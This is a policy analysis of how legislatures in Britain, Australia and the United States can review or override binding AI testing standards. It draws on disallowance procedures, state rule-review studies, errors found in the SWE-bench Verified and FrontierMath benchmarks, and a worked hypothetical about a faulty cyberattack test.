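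Annulment also has limited legal effect. It stops the rule from then on but leaves earlier actions under it valid, and the minister can make a new rule immediately. If the Commons annulled an AI testing rule, a developer fined under it the previous week couldn't use the annulment to cancel the fine.

Neither procedure applies to the tests run by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models. Ministers set up the institute without an Act of Parliament, and developers give it access by agreement. As far as the public record shows, no later Act requires the institute to lay its tests before Parliament. Neither House has a rule to approve or annul, though a committee can question the institute's officials.

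### Safety principles for automated vehicles

Britain's nearest equivalent to a binding AI testing standard covers self-driving vehicles. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the Secretary of State for Transport to write a statement of safety principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without automated vehicles.

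The first statement takes effect only if both Houses approve it. The Secretary of State can't authorise any vehicle under the Act until then, so the scheme can't start if Parliament does nothing. This default is more cautious than the American AI Security Act's rule on late reviews.

A revised statement, by contrast, takes effect 40 days after the Secretary of State lays it before Parliament, unless either House votes against it. The 40 days exclude any time when Parliament is dissolved or between sessions, or when both Houses are away for more than four days, so a minister can't use them up over the summer holiday.

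This would be a sensible arrangement for AI tests. Parliament would have to vote on the basic level of safety before the first model was approved, but evaluators wouldn't need a new vote every time they improved a test. But ministers could begin with vague principles that are easy to approve, then add the controversial numbers in a revision. For vehicles, the 2024 Act limits this by applying its safety aims to revisions too, so a revision that abandoned the comparison with a careful and competent driver would be unlawful. An AI law would need a similarly clear minimum, which is harder to write because a cyberattack test has no obvious equivalent of a good human driver.

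The principles also leave the detailed testing to others. One principle might be that a vehicle should avoid collisions that a careful driver would avoid, while officials decide how many simulated journeys are enough to show that it does. If officials cut that number from one million to 100,000 without changing the principles, the Act's two votes wouldn't apply.

Parliament hasn't yet used these powers. The UK government published a draft statement on 17 June 2026 and planned to ask Parliament to approve the final version in 2027, according to its *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026).

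### Disallowance in Australia

Australia has a stronger version of the British negative procedure. Either the Senate or the House of Representatives can disallow most delegated rules by a majority of those voting. Governments often lack a majority in the elected Senate, so it can realistically disallow rules against their wishes. A government that lost such a vote in the House would be close to losing office.

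In Australia, the government must lay a new rule before each chamber within six sitting days of registering it, or the rule lapses. Members then have 15 sitting days to give notice of a motion to disallow it, and the chamber has another 15 to deal with the motion. If the time runs out before the motion is withdrawn or resolved, the rule is automatically disallowed. The Parliament of Australia's *Delegated legislation, scrutiny and disallowance* describes a case from March 2022 in which the government accepted that some regulations would be disallowed without a vote. An Australian government therefore can't protect a rule by refusing time for debate, as a British government can.

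These time limits can still be long for an AI test. The Senate often sits for only 50 to 60 days a year, so 30 sitting days may take about six months. The rule is usually in force during that time, and disallowance does not cancel it retroactively. Developers could therefore comply with a test for half a year before the Senate removes it.

Unlike the U.S. Congress, the Australian Senate can remove part of a rule, provided that part can stand alone. It could delete an AI regulation's cyberattack threshold and keep the duty to report incidents. But deleting a new provision doesn't necessarily restore the one it replaced. In 2009, senators who wanted to restore an earlier Medicare rebate found that disallowing the new rebate wouldn't be enough. They would have had to disallow the whole set of regulations, including the clause that had repealed the earlier set. Senators would need to check for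 the same problem before deleting a weak new test from an AI regulation, since that might leave no test at all.

### Making a disallowed rule again

For six months after a chamber of Parliament disallows a rule, the Australian government can't make one that is "the same in substance" unless that chamber agrees. This limit followed a dispute in 1931, when the government kept remaking regulations on waterfront workers that the Senate had disallowed. The Senate asked the Governor-General, who represents the monarch, to refuse to approve any more versions. He replied that he couldn't, and Parliament changed the law the next year.

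An Australian government can make a disallowed rule again after six months. The Senate disallowed changes to aviation security regulations in September 2009, the government remade them once the six months had passed, and the Senate disallowed them again in June 2010. The American bar on reissuing a disapproved rule has no time limit. Australia's six-month bar is better suited to AI tests, because a test that was unworkable in January might be reasonable by August.

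Courts have disagreed about how similar two rules must be. In 1943 the High Court took "the same in substance" to mean having largely the same effect, even if some details differed. In 2015 a Federal Court judge read the phrase much more narrowly. After the Senate disallowed an increase in family-court fees, the government brought it back with a $5 difference. The judge allowed this because the new rule wasn't identical to the old one in substance or legal effect. An appeal didn't go ahead.

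On the 1943 reading, an AI agency whose cyberattack test was disallowed probably couldn't reissue it with all new tasks but the same difficulty and passing score. On the 2015 reading, it might only have to change the passing score from 25 tasks to 26. The 1943 reading serves the law's purpose better, because a government can almost always find a trivial change to make. In the fees case, though, the Senate was still able to block the second version by disallowing it too.

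The law also bars the government from making the same rule again while a motion to disallow the original is pending. Otherwise, the government could keep replacing a rule before the chamber had time to vote. But if evaluators revise a test every three months, one unresolved motion could delay a routine update for most of that period or longer.

### How often the Senate disallows rules

The table combines two counts by the Parliament of Australia, *Notices of motion for disallowance 1991–2011* and a later one. The columns don't add up to the number of notices because some motions lapsed at elections, took effect automatically or were still undecided.

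| Period | Notices given | Motions passed | Motions withdrawn | Motions defeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–2000 | 547 | 45 | 368 | 83 |
| 2001–2010 | 325 | 27 | 210 | 56 |
| 2011–June 2018 | 187 | 32 | 93 | 38 |
| Total | 1,059 | 104 | 671 | 177 |

Governments made about 52,000 disallowable rules over almost the same period, so the Senate passed roughly one disallowance motion for every 500 rules. This ratio understates the Senate's influence, because senators often withdraw a motion after getting what they wanted. A Senate committee checks rules for legal and technical faults, such as unfair penalties or an excessive use of ministers' powers. If it finds one, its chair usually gives notice of disallowance to avoid missing the deadline, then withdraws the notice once the minister explains the rule or promises to amend it. The Senate has never rejected the committee's recommendation to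 disallow a rule.

This bargaining depends on ministers keeping their promises. The committee has complained about long delays, during which a rule that everyone agrees is faulty stays in force. The committee also cannot consider the merits of government policy. It could object that an AI test gave an official unlimited discretion, but not that the official had chosen too high a threshold. An individual senator would have to challenge the policy itself, as Senator David Shoebridge did in November 2025 when he gave notice of a motion to disallow naval nuclear safety regulations. The Parliament of Australia's *Disallowance Alert 2026* (2026) shows that the motion was postponed four times that month.

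New governments have also used disallowance to overturn their predecessors' rules. In 1996 one did so through its majority in the House of Representatives. It could instead have made new rules to repeal the old ones, but the Senate could then have disallowed the repeal.

Some Acts exempt rules from this procedure. *Bypassing democracy*, a report on these exemptions, argues that Parliament has given up part of its role in holding ministers to account. A change in how officials write rules can also prevent disallowance. Australia's aviation regulator used to reissue foreign safety directives for aircraft as Australian instruments, which Parliament could disallow. Since October 2009 it has generally required aircraft owners to follow the foreign directives directly. If an Australian law required AI developers to follow the current version of an American test, the Senate would likewise have no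 new instrument to disallow when the Americans changed the test.

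## Judging whether to override a testing standard

A legislature that can overturn a testing standard still has to decide when to do so. Members will rarely know as much about a cyberattack test as the people who wrote it, so they need a reason other than superior expertise to override it.

### Reasons for elected members to intervene

The main argument for legislative review is that a test contains judgements that technical knowledge can't settle. Evaluators can measure that a model completes 25 of 50 attack tasks, but whether that is too many depends on how much risk people should accept in return for the model's benefits. A hospital waiting for a better diagnostic tool and a small water company with weak network security might reasonably want different thresholds. Elected members are accountable to both, unlike evaluators. This argument supports reviewing thresholds and what happens to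 a model that exceeds them, but not technical questions such as whether the scoring software works.

Industry can also capture an agency or an assessor, so that it serves the companies it oversees. Khan points out that OpenAI's proposal would have CAISI develop missing measurement methods together with the companies it measures. She argues that a body free to update its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party it deals with, which in AI is usually a developer. Funding raises a similar concern. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing models, and has exclusive access to part of it. That doesn't prove bias, but a committee should ask who paid for a test the law relies on and who has seen the questions.

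Lobbyists can capture legislators too. *An Empirical Critique of JCAR and the Legislative Veto in Illinois* (Falkoff 2016) cites legal scholar Arthur Bonfield's argument that special interests may find it easier to influence a legislative veto than an ordinary statute, which needs approval from both chambers and the governor. The risk of capture is therefore a better reason to require an open vote of both chambers than to let a dozen members veto a standard.

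### Errors in AI tests

Two corrections in 2026 show how many expert mistakes can survive careful checking. Both concerned capability benchmarks, which researchers and developers use to compare models, and neither benchmark was a legal standard.

The first was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. A model writes a fix for each one, and automated checks decide whether the fix works. Three experts had independently reviewed every problem before OpenAI released the set in August 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later audit of 138 problems that one of its models hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the checks required details that a correct fix didn't need. One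 check, for example, required a function name that the instructions never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the checks tested for features that nobody had asked the model to add.

The 59.4% error rate applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, not to the whole benchmark. A strong model often failed these problems, so they were more likely than the rest to be flawed. OpenAI found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the full set, and there may be more among the 362 it didn't audit.

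OpenAI also found that its own models and those from Anthropic and Google could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, which shows that they had seen them in training. These leaked answers raised the models' scores, while the faulty checks lowered them. In a test for dangerous abilities, a score that is too low could let a dangerous model through, and one that is too high could hold back a safe model. A legislator who hears that a test is "inaccurate" therefore has to ask whether it is too lenient or too strict.

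The other benchmark was FrontierMath, whose problems expert mathematicians had written and vetted. Even so, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in a notice dated 11 May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. On 12 June, after human reviewers had checked the flags, Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

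These errors are a good reason for a legislature to examine a test before giving its results legal consequences. They are a weaker reason to cancel a test, since specialists found the faults in both cases, and Epoch published its corrections about a month after the notice. However, both organisations chose to look for errors and publish them, and an agency defending its test in court would have less reason to do so. A testing law could require an independent audit of the tasks at fixed intervals and make the agency publish the error rate.

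### Objections to legislative override

Critics of override argue that legislators lack the technical staff to judge a test. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on scientific questions, but stopped funding it in 1995, when the office had about 140 permanent staff. Congress could reopen the office or enlarge the science and technology team that GAO set up in 2019. Khan warns that without such capacity, policymakers may only ratify what companies propose. Many state legislatures already use independent evaluators to audit the programmes they fund, and the National Conference of State Legislatures describes this as a way to check whether programmes work.

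New staff would help only if they could work quickly. GAO's audit of how agencies observe the Congressional Review Act's 60-day wait ran from September 2024 to April 2026. An agency might have replaced the test by the time a study that long reached Congress. A small unit of evaluators with security clearances, able to rerun a disputed test within a few weeks, would be more useful for this purpose than a large office that writes long reports.

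Secrecy is a weaker objection to legislative review. Legislators can question a threshold without seeing the tasks in current use, and an agency can publish the share of faulty tasks without revealing any of them.

Lobbying may also distort the decision. A handful of developers pay for a test, while its benefits are spread across a public that will never hear about the attacks it prevented. The developers therefore have more reason to lobby, and it is usually easier to stop Congress from acting than to make it act. This is a serious problem if Congress must approve a test before it takes effect, because a company can defeat the test by preventing a vote. It is much less serious if the test takes effect unless Congress disapproves it, because preventing a vote then keeps the test in force.

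The hardest objection to answer is that cancelling a standard may leave nothing in its place. After the two 2017 disapprovals that Hart-Curran discusses, the agencies took about two years to issue a replacement in one case and seven in the other. Khan similarly warns that if Congress preempted state laws before federal evaluation methods existed, neither system would work in the meantime. Congress can avoid a gap by passing a statute that keeps the old test in force until a new one is ready. It can't do this in a resolution of disapproval, because the Act fixes the resolution's wording.

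### How fast reviews and models move

Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single capabilities index. Seventeen models led the index between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. The table compares this with how long reviews and corrections take. The session-day figures use the 2025–26 congressional calendar.

| Process | Time | Equivalent in seven-week leads |
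|---|---|---|
| Epoch's correction of FrontierMath after its notice | About 1 month | Less than 1 |
| Review period of 60 session days | About 4½ months | Nearly 3 |
| Review of a rule submitted on 28 August 2025, including the second period | About 9 months | 5 or 6 |
| SWE-bench Verified, from its release to OpenAI's advice to stop using it | 18 months | About 11 |

If Congress began a review because of one leading model, two or three others could easily have overtaken it before the vote. Members would be unlikely to keep up if they tried to judge each version of a test against the newest model.

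But the seven-week figure makes progress look more abrupt than it is, because Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error. Epoch AI reports that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. That is about two points in seven weeks and five in four and a half months. GPT-5.2 scored about four points more than GPT-5, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. GPT-5's score has a 90% confidence interval from about 147 to 156, so a typical two-point change at the top could be statistical noise. The index also measures general ability rather than skill at cyberattacks.

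A benchmark saturates when the best models score close to the maximum, and the time this takes is more relevant to a testing standard. Epoch AI estimates it at one to three years. It reports that GPT-4o solved 6% of a set of mock competition mathematics problems in May 2024, and GPT-5 solved 91% in August 2025. Researchers published GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in October 2021, and GPT-4 scored 92% on it 17 months later. Congress would therefore have time to review each new generation of tests, though not every revision.

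Saturation also means something different in a safety test. If every new model completes all 50 attack tasks, the test still correctly places them above a threshold of 25, but it can no longer show whether one of them is much more dangerous than the rest, or whether a developer's next model will be.

A statute or rule can settle who must test, at what point before release, and what follows from a bad result, while evaluators change the tasks, so the law itself doesn't have to change every seven weeks. A duty to test before release doesn't become obsolete when another company's model takes the lead. A slow review delays protection mainly when the law requires the legislature's approval before a standard takes effect.

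### Whether the threat of review changes what agencies write

An agency that expects legislators to reject a rule may weaken it, improve it or never propose it. Researchers have looked for these effects mainly in the states. At least 24 states have some form of legislative veto, according to the State Democracy Research Initiative, a research centre at the University of Wisconsin.

The most detailed count comes from Idaho. *Taking the REINS of the Administrative State* (Adams and Frost, 2024) examined 1,922 sets of new or amended rules that agencies sent to the legislature for its 2010–2019 sessions. Legislators rejected 1.6% completely and 3.6% in part. Committees finished their reviews an average of about 32 days into the session, which weakens the claim that an approval requirement must paralyse a legislature. But Idaho's legislature reviews rules only for consistency with the underlying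 law, and Republicans held the governorship and large majorities in both chambers throughout. Adams had also been the state's regulatory chief.

Adams and Frost suspect that deterrence had more effect than the rejections themselves, which removed only about two pages of regulation a year, but they couldn't measure the deterrence. The low rejection rate is equally consistent with agencies having learned to avoid rejection and with the legislature rarely looking closely.

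*Separation of Powers and the Politics of Administrative Rule Review* (2015) comes closer to measuring how review affects policy. It compared the costs of complying with environmental rules across states and over time. Costs tended to be lower where the legislature or governor could review rules. Democratic-controlled legislatures used their powers to reduce costs less than Republican ones did, but only where the legislature could amend or veto a rule without the governor's approval. This suggests that legislators' preferences, and not only the extra paperwork, affected costs. These findings are only associations, because states don't adopt review powers at random. Compliance costs are also an indirect measure of how strict a rule is.

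*State Legislative Influence over Agency Rulemaking*, a 2005 survey of agency heads by Gerber, Maestas and Dometrius, also found that agency heads thought strong powers of prior review gave a legislature less influence where the governor could check those powers. The survey recorded what officials believed, so it can't show which clauses they changed.

Illinois has the longest record. Falkoff's data on the state's joint committee cover 1978 to 2014, when it reviewed nearly all of more than 20,000 proposed rules. The committee recommended improvements to thousands of them, and agencies usually responded. For most of those years it couldn't permanently block a rule by itself, so agencies may have accepted many changes because the changes were sensible or because the agencies wanted good relations with legislators. Falkoff also cites Marcus Ethridge's 1984 study of three states, which found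 that review had probably changed the substance of policy and that political influence helped determine what committees did.

Iowa's Administrative Rules Review Committee can object to an agency's rule without cancelling it. The agency then bears the burden of proof in any later lawsuit over the rule and has to pay a successful challenger's litigation costs (Anderson and Poynor, 2012, *A Constitutional and Empirical Analysis of Iowa's Administrative Rules Review Committee Procedure*). A similar objection to an AI test would leave the test in force but give the agency a strong reason to check it for errors.

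Bruff and Gellhorn's *Congressional Control of Administrative Regulation* (1977) studied the histories of five federal programmes under the legislative vetoes that *Chadha* later ended. It concluded that a general veto was unlikely to make administration more efficient. Five case histories can show how agencies and committees negotiated, but not how common the effects of those negotiations were.

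None of these studies concerns technical tests for AI, and rules that agencies decided not to write are hard to count. The Wisconsin ruling of July 2025, which ended a committee's power to block rules, makes a better study possible. Researchers could compare the rules that Wisconsin agencies proposed before and after the ruling with those proposed in a state whose review powers stayed the same.

### A disputed cyber-risk test

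Suppose Congress receives a binding rule on 1 March 2027. As in the MT-7 example, the test has 50 cyberattack tasks, and a developer must hold back any model that completes at least 25. Developers complain that ten of the tasks are faulty.

Members first need to know what kind of fault it is. Suppose the ten tasks have leaked, and a model has memorised the solutions. It completes 27 of the 50 tasks, including nine of the leaked ones. It therefore completes 18 of the 40 sound tasks, or 45%, which is below the halfway mark, so the rule has probably held back a model that should have passed.

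Now suppose that the scoring software rejects successful attacks that use an unexpected method, much as the checks in SWE-bench Verified rejected correct fixes. A model is credited with 22 tasks, but reviewers find that it also completed six of the faulty ones. Its true total is 28, so it passed when the rule should have stopped it. Cancelling the test would leave that model on the market and allow the next one to be released without this check.

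| Option | Time needed | How easily Congress can reverse it | Risk left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for evidence | Weeks for a reply, possibly over a year for a GAO study | Nothing to reverse | Only what the faulty test already misses |
| Postpone by statute | Weeks on an urgent bill, otherwise months or longer | Ends on its own date, or earlier by another statute | Models released during the delay, unless another law covers them |
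| Amend the statute | Months or years | Needs another statute | Little, if the old test applies until the new one is ready |
| Disapprove the rule | Two weeks from first vote to signature for the ergonomics rule, often months | Hard, because of the bar on reissuing a similar rule | Everything the rule covered, until a replacement takes effect |

A committee should start by asking the agency for the results for each task, an independent check of the ten disputed tasks, and new scores for several older models with those ten excluded. A month is a reasonable deadline for so few tasks. In the meantime, a member could introduce a resolution of disapproval by the end of April to keep the fast track available, much as an Australian committee gives notice of disallowance while it waits for a minister's reply.

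If removing the disputed tasks doesn't change which older models pass, the agency can replace the tasks and Congress can leave the rule alone. If the test has wrongly failed some models, the agency could temporarily use the 40 sound tasks with a threshold of 20. If it has wrongly passed some, the agency should correct the scoring immediately, and a postponement would only add to the danger.

A postponement makes sense if the agency can't correct the test quickly and the errors are holding back safe models. Congress could suspend the duty to hold a model back but keep the duties to run the test and report the results. Suspending the whole rule for six months would be much riskier. At the recent pace, three or four new models could take the lead in that time, and their developers wouldn't have to test them under the rule.

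Members should amend the statute if they disagree with the policy, for example because they think the law should require extra safeguards rather than stop a release. They should avoid writing the test tasks into the law, since correcting one would then take another Act of Congress.

Disapproval is reasonable only if the fault affects the whole rule and the agency won't fix it. That might be the case if scores on the practice network were unrelated to a model's ability to attack real networks. Even then, members should first check whether a state law or an earlier federal rule would still cover the risk. Like the two statutory options, disapproval would need President Trump's signature in 2027 or enough votes to override his veto, whereas a committee can send its questions the day the complaint arrives.
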